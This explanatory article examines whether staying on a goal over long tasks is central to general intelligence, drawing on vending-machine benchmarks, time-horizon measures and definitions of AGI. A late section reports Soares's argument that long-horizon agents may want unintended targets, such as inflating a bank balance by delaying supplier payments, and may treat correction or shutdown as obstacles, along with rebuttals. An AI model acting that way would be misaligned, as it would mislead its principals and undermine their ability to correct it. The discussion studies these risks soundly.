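# Whether staying on a goal over long tasks is central to general intelligence

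## What it means to stay coherent over a long task

General intelligence, in people or machines, is roughly the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much of that ability consists of staying on a goal. Some hold that a system that can pursue one aim through hours, months or years of work has the essence of general intelligence. Others define intelligence by reasoning, learning or breadth of skill, and treat persistence as a separate trait or as something engineers can add afterwards. The question became more important in practice when companies began to offer language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for whole projects as well as single questions. Part of the difficulty is that "coherent" and "long" each have several meanings, so people who agree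 that persistence matters to intelligence may mean quite different things.

### A shop that has to last a year

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine, which is about as simple as a business gets. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine running. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, e-mails them to ask what they sell, places an order, waits a few days for the goods, sends a helper program to move them from storage into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the month and the day of the week. If the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. A later version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries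 and customers who demand refunds.

One of Anthropic's Claude models has also done this task outside simulations. In *Project Vend*, it ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

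Hardly any single step in running a vending machine is difficult. If a machine sells six cans of cola a day and deliveries take four days, simple multiplication shows that it is time to reorder when the stock falls to 24 cans. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk on the test, contrasts answering a question about how to run a business with keeping one in operation. Keeping a business in operation makes demands that no single question does.

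The model must still be trying to make money in the ninth month, even though nobody repeats the goal. Each morning it receives a list of yesterday's sales and any new e-mail, and it must work out for itself whether to place an order, change a price or do nothing. It must also notice when something has gone wrong, which is hard because the mistakes are easy to miss. For example, it might treat a confirmed order as a delivery, or cans in storage as cans on the shelf. It would then base tomorrow's decisions on a false belief, and later decisions on the results. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related simulation with a network of machines, every restocking visit costs money, so confusing stored cans with stocked ones does too. The model must also return to unfinished work after an interruption. A refund demand might take up a morning when an order is half finished, and nothing in the customer's e-mail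 mentions the order.

### Agents, context windows and harnesses

A language model by itself answers a request and stops. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop continues until the model or something else stops it.

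At each turn the model can use only a limited amount of text, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In most of Backlund and Petersson's experiments, the agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history. By summer, it would no longer see a price that a supplier promised in March unless the price appeared again in more recent text.

Bringing it back is one job of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes, restarts it and checks its work. The shop's harness supplied a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that the agent could search by meaning, along with the e-mail account and the helper program. Where the agent ends and the harness begins is partly a matter of convention. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, counts only the model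 and the way it is prompted as the agent and assigns the loop to the harness. The boundary affects what gets credit for staying on the goal. If an agent does so only because the harness reminds it every morning, like a forgetful person with a good diary, one can credit the agent alone or the agent and the harness together.

### Senses of coherence

Goal coherence means keeping one's actions directed at the same goal, and consistent with earlier steps, for the whole of a task. Chen and colleagues define coherence in nearly the same way, as actions that stay consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Because this representation can evolve, an agent can change its plan and remain coherent. For example, a shopkeeper who switches from lemonade to hot chocolate in November has changed the plan but kept the goal. Coherence fails when the agent forgets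 a commitment, contradicts what it did before or gradually shifts towards another goal. Researchers call this last failure goal drift.

An agent can stay coherent and still fail. If it runs a shop, it can pursue profit faithfully for a year and go bankrupt because it stocks soft drinks that customers don't want. An agent can also change goals without losing coherence. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals can change as a project goes on. If the owner writes in June that the shop should now clear its stock and close, an agent that obeys has a new goal and has not drifted. The hard cases are those where nobody has issued a new instruction but the old one no longer quite fits. The definition can't settle these cases without some view of what the owner would want.

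In decision theory, the study of rational choice, "coherence" is a property of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers lemonade to water, cola to lemonade, and water to cola. A supplier can profit from this circle by trading the agent lemonade for its water and a small fee, then cola for the lemonade and another fee, then water for the cola and a third fee. The agent has its water back but has paid three times. Avoiding such circles is a basic requirement of rational preference in the standard theory, and it concerns how choices fit together, regardless of how long the task is.

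An agent can be coherent in either sense without being coherent in the other. It might rank outcomes by profit in January and by the number of friendly e-mails in July. Its preferences would be consistent on any given day, but its goal would have drifted over the year. Another agent might have circular preferences among soft drinks and still run the shop at a profit, as long as no supplier discovered and exploited them. Decision theorists also study consistency over time, which brings the two senses closer, but an agent can steadily prefer profit and still lose track of what it ordered.

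Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses coherence in a third sense, to mean balance among abilities. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with something like the human range.) A plain average of test scores lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages, each of which raises the scores to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula becomes the geometric mean in the limit at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50 by the ordinary average, 30 by the geometric mean and 18 by the harmonic mean. Fourati's measure is the average of these values over all *p* from −1 to 1.

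The choice makes a large difference. On the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 for OpenAI's model GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58% and Fourati's figure is 24%, mainly because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories. But keeping to a goal is not one of the ten abilities, which range from general knowledge to speed. A system could therefore get full marks for this kind of coherence and still lose track of its goal at the shop in March, while one that could neither see nor hear would score badly even though it might be able to run the shop for a decade.

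### What makes a task long

A run of the original shop simulation lasts at most 2,000 messages. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours of real time, and one model reached the 222nd simulated day. Backlund and Petersson also had a person play the game for five hours. The length of the task could be given in messages, tokens, real time or simulated days, which all measure different things.

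The number of dependent steps matters most for goal coherence. A step depends on an earlier one if nobody could sensibly take it without knowing how the earlier one turned out. A long-horizon task is one that needs many such steps, however much time or text it takes. METR, which evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. METR's typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

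Dependent steps are hard to count, so people use related measures such as turns. A slide from Petersson's talk, reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), lists about 10 turns for several tests of tool use, 75 for typical software repairs and 2,000 for the year-long shop. The comparison comes from the makers of the shop test, the longest on the slide. Turns also differ from the messages counted in the original simulation, and neither count equals the number of dependent steps, since an agent may check its bank balance daily even when no later step depends on the result.

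The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon, which is based on human working time, or how long a skilled person would need for a task. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates the figure from a model's results on tasks of many lengths. Human working time is only loosely related to the number of dependent steps in a task, since a person may spend three hours on a single hard idea or on two hundred small corrections. The five hours in the shop experiment record how long one person played, not how long a skilled person would need to finish, so they don't measure human working time in this sense.

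The name "time horizon" invites a mistake that METR has had to correct repeatedly. It does not mean the length of time for which an agent can work on its own. A note on the measure's limits by METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace at the given success rate. The agent's own running time is usually much shorter, because on tasks that they complete agents tend to be several times faster than people. Running time can also be much longer than the work warrants. An agent that waits overnight for a supplier's reply has run for twelve hours and decided nothing. (Simulated time is different again: in the shop, the agent can skip to the next morning with a single command.)

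People most often use the length of text as a proxy for the other quantities. Chen and colleagues distinguish a long horizon, which is a property of the task, from a long context, which is a property of the model, and long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. Long-term memory means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Each of the three can occur without the others. Finding one sentence in a ten-million-word archive involves a lot of text but hardly any dependent steps. The agent running the shop worked through a great many steps with a window of 30,000 tokens. The figure of 25 million tokens overstates the amount of material, since the agent rereads much of its recent history at every turn and the total presumably counts the same passages many times.

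### Three claims about coherence and intelligence

The constitutive claim is that goal coherence is part of what general intelligence is. On this view, someone who calls a mind generally intelligent when it can't stick to any purpose is misusing the term, or at best describing an incomplete mind. A definition of general intelligence that fits every clear case without mentioning goals or persistence would count against the claim.

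The necessity claim is that a system cannot be generally intelligent without goal coherence, even if the two are different things. Similarly, a brain cannot think without a blood supply, though the blood supply is not part of thinking. One clear case of a person or machine that cannot keep to a goal but is generally intelligent by other standards would count against the claim. Backlund and Petersson cite a similar-sounding speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that long-term coherence is what models with expert knowledge still need to become AI systems that do most remote work. But Schulman's point is about jobs, and it leads to the necessity claim only if we also assume that whatever cannot hold down a job is not generally intelligent.

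The diagnostic claim is that success on long tasks is a good measure of general intelligence. This claim would be weaker if scores on long tasks varied with other factors, such as the quality of the harness or specialized training in one trade, while other measures of intelligence stayed the same.

The constitutive claim normally implies the necessity claim, but it may not if "intelligence" is like "health", a bundle of things, some of which may be absent. Neither claim alone supports the diagnostic claim. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature for twenty years, and nobody takes this as a sign of intelligence. The diagnostic claim could be true even if the other two were false, just as fever is a good sign of infection although many infections occur without it.

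METR concedes in its note that there is "a good argument" that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. If that argument is sound, any system with a finite time horizon falls short of AGI, which is close to the necessity claim. But it would not follow that a model with a ten-hour horizon is more generally intelligent than one with a five-hour horizon, and the diagnostic claim has to support that comparison.

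## Definitions of intelligence, with and without persistence

Psychologists and computer scientists have given dozens of definitions of intelligence, and whether the constitutive claim holds depends on which one we use. Many mention goals, and a few mention keeping to one. To see how much persistence each definition requires, imagine a system that answers any question as well as the best human expert and then stops. It can explain how to run the vending machine shop, when to reorder cola and which supplier looks dishonest. But it never starts a project, and it does nothing unless someone asks it a question. If goal coherence is part of intelligence, this system should lack some part of intelligence.

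### Definitions that mention goals

Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, summed up intelligence as comprehension, inventiveness, direction and criticism, according to Today in Science History's *Alfred Binet Quotes*. English-language accounts often expand "direction" into a tendency to take and maintain a "definite direction". That comes close to goal coherence, since someone who wandered from one good idea to the next would lack part of what Binet meant. But Binet may have meant direction within a single train of thought, which the answering system can maintain through a long proof. Elsewhere he wrote that the fundamental faculty is judgement, which he equated with good sense, initiative and adapting to circumstances. The answering system has plenty of good sense but no initiative.

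Binet's test was much narrower than either description. It had 30 short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. The examiner chose each task, so a child who could not organise an afternoon alone might still do well. The scores nevertheless predicted how children did at school, which takes years, so performance on short tasks can be some evidence of performance on long ones.

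David Wechsler, whose tests later became standard for adults, defined intelligence as involving the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". This definition requires purpose but not duration, because even a brief act such as posting a letter is purposeful. The answering system thinks rationally, but whether it acts purposefully depends on whether answering counts as acting.

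John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The other parts presumably include money, strength and luck. Remembering in May what one ordered in April is a matter of storing and using information, so it seems to belong to the computational part. Caring whether the shop sells any cola arguably doesn't. If so, the answering system may have all the intelligence it needs to run a shop and lack only the inclination. (Nate Soares argues that long tasks require something like wanting, which would make this division hard to keep.)

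In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a common core in a collection of definitions that includes Wechsler's and McCarthy's, along with Binet's remark on judgement. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition doesn't mention reasoning, planning or learning because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are. Anything that makes an agent fail therefore counts against its intelligence, whether the cause is bad logic or a forgotten order. The definition includes persistence without naming it, but only to the extent that the goals require it.

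### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into an equation, which makes it possible to ask how far that is. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own way of earning it. A chess environment might pay for a win and a shop environment for profit. The agent's intelligence is then

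Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect on average in environment μ.

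K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

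The equation sets no limit on how long an effort may last. A common alternative discounts future rewards, multiplying each by a factor such as 0.95 for every cycle before it arrives. An agent judged this way has little reason to look more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any such cut-off because some task will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead from then on, so a test that ended at cycle 100 would rank the two agents in the wrong order.

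Another of their examples is a playground slide. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident, and generally scores lower than one that looks two steps ahead. The measure therefore favors agents that can give up a reward now for a larger one later, though looking two steps ahead is much less demanding than planning for a year in the shop.

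The weights can nevertheless make persistence almost irrelevant. Suppose there are only two environments. One has a complexity of 10 bits and gives its full reward of 1 for a single correct answer. The other has a complexity of 15 bits and gives the same reward only after a long unbroken effort, such as a year in which the shop never runs out of stock. Their weights are 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and 2^(−15), or 1/32,768, so the single answer counts 32 times as much as the year of work. An agent that succeeds at both scores 33/32,768. An agent that gives the answer but always fails at the long effort scores 32/32,768, only about 3% less. This result depends partly on the limit on total reward. If the year in the shop could earn a reward of 32 instead of 1, the two environments would count equally.

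The measure does not always favour short tasks, because a long task can have low complexity. An environment that gives a reward only after ten thousand correct alternations between "up" and "down" has a very short description, while one question about a particular enzyme might need a long one. If the two complexities in the example were swapped, the agent that couldn't sustain an effort would lose 32/33 of the attainable score. How central persistence is to the full measure depends on how much of the total weight lies on environments that require long efforts. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

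The answer also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure description length. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of five bits was enough to produce the ratio of 32 to 1. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as "highly nontrivial" and treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one of a family that allows any non-negative weights. Someone convinced that persistence is the essence of intelligence could choose weights that favour long efforts, but those weights would reflect that belief without supporting it.

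The answering system should score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, even on tasks that last a year, if somebody connects its answers to actions. The environment always moves first, so the agent never has to begin anything. In each cycle it only has to work out what to do next, given everything that has happened so far, and a system that can answer any question can answer that one. It doesn't need its own memory, because the agent receives the whole history at every turn. Without the connection, the system sits idle and earns only the rewards an environment gives for doing nothing. Legg and Hutter accept that something without an objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they add that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Whether the answering system counts as intelligent on this measure therefore depends on whether the loop that turns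 its answers into actions is part of the agent or part of its harness.

### Definitions by breadth and learning

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, found early in the twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at pattern puzzles. Spearman attributed these correlations to a general factor, g, and some researchers define intelligence as g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this literature, even though it contains a definition.

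This definition does not refer to goals or time. Whether people with a high g also keep to their goals has to be tested by experiment, as in studies of goal neglect, in which people fail to act on a requirement they can still state. Standard intelligence tests consist of short problems that the examiner sets, so the answering system should do extremely well on them. Applying the definition to machines requires some caution. Legg and Hutter point out that a bundle of specialised programs for number series, shape puzzles and analogies might get a respectable IQ and be almost useless outside the test. The g factor also describes how scores vary together across a group, so one machine's scores are not enough to calculate it.

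Legg and Hutter quote a statement, signed by 52 experts on intelligence, that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. The statement does not mention carrying out plans.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In his view, skill at a task shows little by itself, because a programmer can build it in or produce it with enormous amounts of training data. He instead judges a system by how well it turns limited experience into skill across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start and how different the tasks are from its experience. A system could learn a new card game from three hands and drop it after the fourth without being any less intelligent in this sense. Persistence matters only if the chosen range includes tasks that need it, or if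 learning itself requires a long effort. The answering system's lack of projects would not count against it, but it might still do badly by this definition because, if it already knows everything, it has no chance to show that it can learn.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Persistence is not one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities,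 such as smell and touch, and derived their ten from the rest.

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points. The scores for two OpenAI models were as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
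| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are results from 2025, and newer models may score quite differently. (The total for GPT-5 is a point below the 58% that Fourati used.)

Two items on the list are close to goal coherence. Planning, as part of reasoning, is worth one point out of 100. In a typical problem, the system has to plan a 14-day trip through three European cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend, but it doesn't have to carry out the plan. Long-term memory storage includes applying a user's rules and corrections "consistently and unprompted over time". That is closer to what the shop requires, but it is only one of several skills that share four points.

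Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, so a system must have every ability on their list, even those with small weights. A system with 99 points that could not plan would fall short. The weights determine only how much progress a partial score shows. Finishing a long project is not on the list, so the definition leaves persistence out, however one weights the ten abilities.

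Hendrycks and colleagues expect a missing ability to ruin long projects. Developers often make up for the lack of long-term memory by putting large amounts of text into the context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A system that scored 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the full profile of scores along with the total. Fourati's measure gives such gaps more weight. Fourati raised only memory storage, from 0 to 30%, in a hypothetical successor to GPT-5. This change can raise the ordinary average by only three points, but Fourati's figure rose substantially. On either measure, memory is part of intelligence, and success on long tasks is one of its consequences.

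The answering system could in principle score 100%, since every test item is something an examiner asks for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performance on request is enough, although the structure of their approach excludes autonomous agency. Their list of related concepts strongly suggests that it is enough. It defines "Self-Sustaining AI", separately from AGI, as an AI that can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They write that some of the types on the list could arrive before AGI and others after it, which leaves room for a general intelligence that never takes on a task of its own.

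### Definitions with a time limit or a job

A definition of general intelligence can also use time as its scale. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, gives human experts a time limit, t, and calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most of them at most kinds of mental work, however long the system takes. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and give legal opinions, a one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI would found companies and write large pieces of software. METR's time horizon is also measured in human time, but a system can have a long time horizon without outperforming any experts.

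Ngo gives several reasons for expecting longer tasks to be harder for AI. One is that people still struggle to stay coherent over time, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. But early humans had no projects as complex as writing an operating system, even if they had to choose hunting grounds months ahead. Evolution may therefore not have selected strongly for the coherence such projects need. If it didn't, human failures are weak evidence of how hard that coherence is to build.

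Ngo's other reasons mostly concern training. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more real time, so developers can gather fewer examples. An agent that learned only by running real shops for a year at a time, for example, would get one result a year. Ngo also mentions possible weaknesses in the design of current models, but puts little weight on them. These training problems are good reasons to expect machines to master long tasks late, but they don't support the constitutive claim, because they would be equally good reasons if persistence had nothing to do with the nature of intelligence.

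The scale more or less ends at a year, because Ngo expects a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything. He thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be divided into parts that don't require understanding the whole project. In mathematics, though, finding the right division is often the hardest part, and it requires understanding how the parts fit together.

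In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that the length of a task matters less than what a person does during it. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a month, he said, but the work divides easily. By contrast, he had spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The concepts he built up in those weeks let him say immediately how a weaker laser would affect the device. If he is right, long tasks are often hard because they require learning, and staying on the goal may be easy by comparison. Ngo replied that a really good summary of the book would also require exploring a rich web of ideas. He did not expect AI to become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but he expected this to happen closer together in time than one would otherwise think.

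The answering system would pass the one-hour test, since most tasks of that length end in an answer or a document, but it would probably fail at one month, when many tasks consist of carrying something out. Ngo separates planning from carrying out a plan. In 2023 he predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write better multi-step plans than any individual person in many fields, but that the best people would still be better at pursuing a plan robustly over several days. He added that a written plan is of limited use, because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

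Some investors are also impressed by agents that adjust along the way. *2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as the ability to "figure things out", which takes knowledge, reasoning and repeated attempts. The firm argues that long-horizon agents provide the repeated attempts, and calls these agents "functionally AGI". In its main example, an agent looks for someone to handle a company's relations with software developers. The agent finds that job titles reveal little, searches for conference speakers instead, drops a candidate who has just changed jobs and settles on one person after 31 minutes. The answering system would not qualify, because it doesn't try again unless someone asks. But changing course for half an hour is different from sticking to a goal for months, and Sequoia Capital itself calls its definition functional rather than technical.

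OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra quotes this definition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where she disputes the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met it. The word "autonomous" excludes a system that only answers questions, even if its answers replaced all human consultants. Hendrycks and colleagues object to tying AGI to economic value, since the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Employers have good reason to care whether a system can finish a project unattended, but that alone does not make this ability part of intelligence.

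## The argument that long tasks require something like wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that a system can complete long tasks without wanting something, even if one that answers any question but never starts a project seems to show that knowledge doesn't require wanting. In November 2023, language models were poor at large engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. If he is right, developers who build a system that can finish long projects also build one that wants something, whether they mean to or not.

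### From obstacles to wanting

Soares calls his own post vague, but its main argument has four steps:

1. Long projects in the real world meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed reliably anyway, a system must steer back towards its target after each obstacle.
3. Steering towards the same target from many starting points and past many obstacles is what "wanting" means in the behavioural sense.
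4. A system that reliably succeeds at long projects therefore wants something in the behavioural sense.

The claim about obstacles is empirical, and it fits some long tasks better than others. When a system runs a shop, suppliers go out of business, deliveries get lost and a cold July makes the sales forecast wrong. But a program can calculate a billion digits of pi through a very long chain of dependent steps without anything unexpected happening. The argument therefore applies only to long tasks in a world that the system can't fully predict, which is the kind Soares has in mind.

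The need to steer back is partly a matter of logic, since an agent that sets off in a new direction whenever something goes wrong won't reliably arrive where it was first heading. An agent with a plan that covered every possibility in advance wouldn't need to steer, but whether such plans are feasible is an empirical question. Soares had argued in an earlier comment that they are far too big, using the example of a biologist who runs 20 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, and chooses each one in light of the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. Surprising results also tend to call for new concepts, so the planner would have to work out what to think after billions of experiments that never happen, while a biologist who waits for the results has to think about only 20.

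Soares gets from steering to wanting by definition. He borrows an illustration from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. His definition doesn't cover feelings or the mechanism inside. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent plays wants checkmate to some extent, but, as one reader objected, it does nothing if the opponent overturns the board. An autopilot holds its course through gusts of wind but can't buy fuel. By Soares's definition, both want very little because they cope with so few kinds of obstacle.

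The definition needs care because almost any behaviour can be described as pursuing something. If an agent bankrupts the shop in March, we can always say that it wanted to be bankrupt in March. Testing the claim requires naming the target first and then varying the obstacles. Soares also leaves it unclear how much of his conclusion is true by definition. He writes that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". It would be a contradiction if his conclusion followed from the definition alone, and a surprise if it depended mostly on facts about obstacles and plans.

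Wanting in this sense is nearly the same as goal coherence, but it also requires the agent to get past obstacles. Soares therefore gives a reason to think that unpredictable long tasks require goal coherence. To conclude that general intelligence requires it too, we also have to assume that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry out such tasks.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, rejected that assumption in the comments on the post. He argued that GPT-4 was already a human-level general intelligence, because it did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that people can do entirely in text. He thought it unfair to disqualify GPT-4 for being unable to write a coherent series of novels or complete a big engineering project, since most people can't either. But most people do hold down jobs and bring up children, which takes years, and a comparison restricted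 to text tasks leaves these out. Another reader accepted Demski's usage but wanted to reserve "AGI" for whatever gives humans their capacity for unlimited technological progress. That capacity may not depend much on individual persistence, though, because people made most of this progress in groups and over many generations.

### Wanting something other than the training target

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system good at long tasks must robustly pursue some target, but not necessarily the one its developers trained it on or the one its users ask for. He thinks the target will probably be a messy mix of things that correlated with success in training.

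His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on copies of their genes, either directly or by helping relatives. People wanted good meals, warmth and admiring friends, which used to lead to more surviving descendants, so an observer of early humans might have concluded that they were trying to pass on their genes. When people invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

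Similarly, developers might train an agent on thousands of simulated shops and reward it for profit. The agent might come to want full shelves, friendly e-mails or a large bank balance, all of which accompanied profit in the simulation. The difference would appear only in a real shop where the agent could get what it wanted without increasing profit, for example by delaying payments to suppliers to raise the bank balance. Whether this happens is an empirical question about training, so one could accept all four steps of the main argument and still expect agents to want what their developers intended.

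Soares's warning depends on both claims. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles and wants something nobody intended may treat an attempt to correct it or shut it down as another obstacle. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed Soares's post a year later, agreed that long tasks and wanting are linked, but he found the link obvious and thought the warning didn't follow from it. In his view, an AI can want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as people do, and it can act on the second want when the two conflict. For example, a shopkeeper who wants profit may still close the shop because the owner asks.

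People's wants also differ in how strongly they resist change. One reader observed that many of her goals form and dissolve without resistance, like a business that makes apple pies while they sell and closes when they don't. Someone replied that the business is only a means, and that its owners' wish for money or status is much harder to change. The example still matters for long tasks, because a business can run for ten years and overcome many obstacles without anyone wanting pies for their own sake.

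### Good answers for any goal

Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, wrote the most detailed reply. Suppose we ask a system which action would produce the most of some outcome X, and it answers well. It might want X, or it might just be good at working out the effects of actions. To find out, we can ask it how to produce a different outcome, Y. If it answers equally well, its skill does not come from a desire for X. Similarly, a travel agent can plan a trip to Oslo or Rome without wanting to go to either.

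The same test could apply to a shop. Someone could ask a model to run a shop for a year and make as much profit as possible, then to run an identical shop and give away as many drinks as possible before the money runs out. If the model does both equally well, its goal comes from the request. If it keeps going back to charging for drinks in the second shop, the model itself has a tendency towards profit, or at least towards normal shopkeeping.

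Soares's defenders replied with his argument about plans. A system asked for a year-long plan can't give a complete one at the start, because the world is unpredictable. It must either give up, propose a plan in which some other reasoner makes decisions along the way, or ask for regular reports and supply one action at a time. Soares thinks that in the last case, calling the system an "oracle", a common name for an AI that only answers questions, is merely reassuring, because the system is steering events. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, couldn't see why this mattered. Asking a system many times which action is best doesn't seem very different from asking it once, and a system that doesn't want anything when it is first asked may still not want anything after a thousand questions.

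Greenblatt seems right that being asked again doesn't give the answering system a desire, and someone can change the goal between the 400th question and the 401st. But the argument about plans does show that answers alone won't complete a year-long task, because something has to ask the questions, report what has happened and keep asking about the same goal.

Christiano also objected to the way Soares treated the evidence. A weak system might be unable to want things or do long tasks, so its apparent lack of wants wouldn't be evidence about stronger systems. But models were getting better at longer and longer tasks and still didn't seem to want anything in the sense that worried Soares. Christiano thought anyone who had expected otherwise should change their mind at least a little. He asked Soares for an example of a task that AI couldn't do before it had wants, and suspected the answer would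 be something like going to the moon.

One of Soares's defenders offered an example he had given elsewhere, which was to train a model only on text written up to 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should aim for, and see whether it comes up with indirect answers that researchers found only later, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. This would be a good test of original thought, but it is a single question with no obstacles to work around, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to persistence or wanting.

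Soares had mentioned a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing as a task that AI was bad at. Christiano pointed out that a writer can first decide what will happen and then add hints of it, which makes the task a series of fairly ordinary steps. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but because of how developers train them. A system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes along with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no reason to connect it to task length in particular.

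### Goals that come with the prompt

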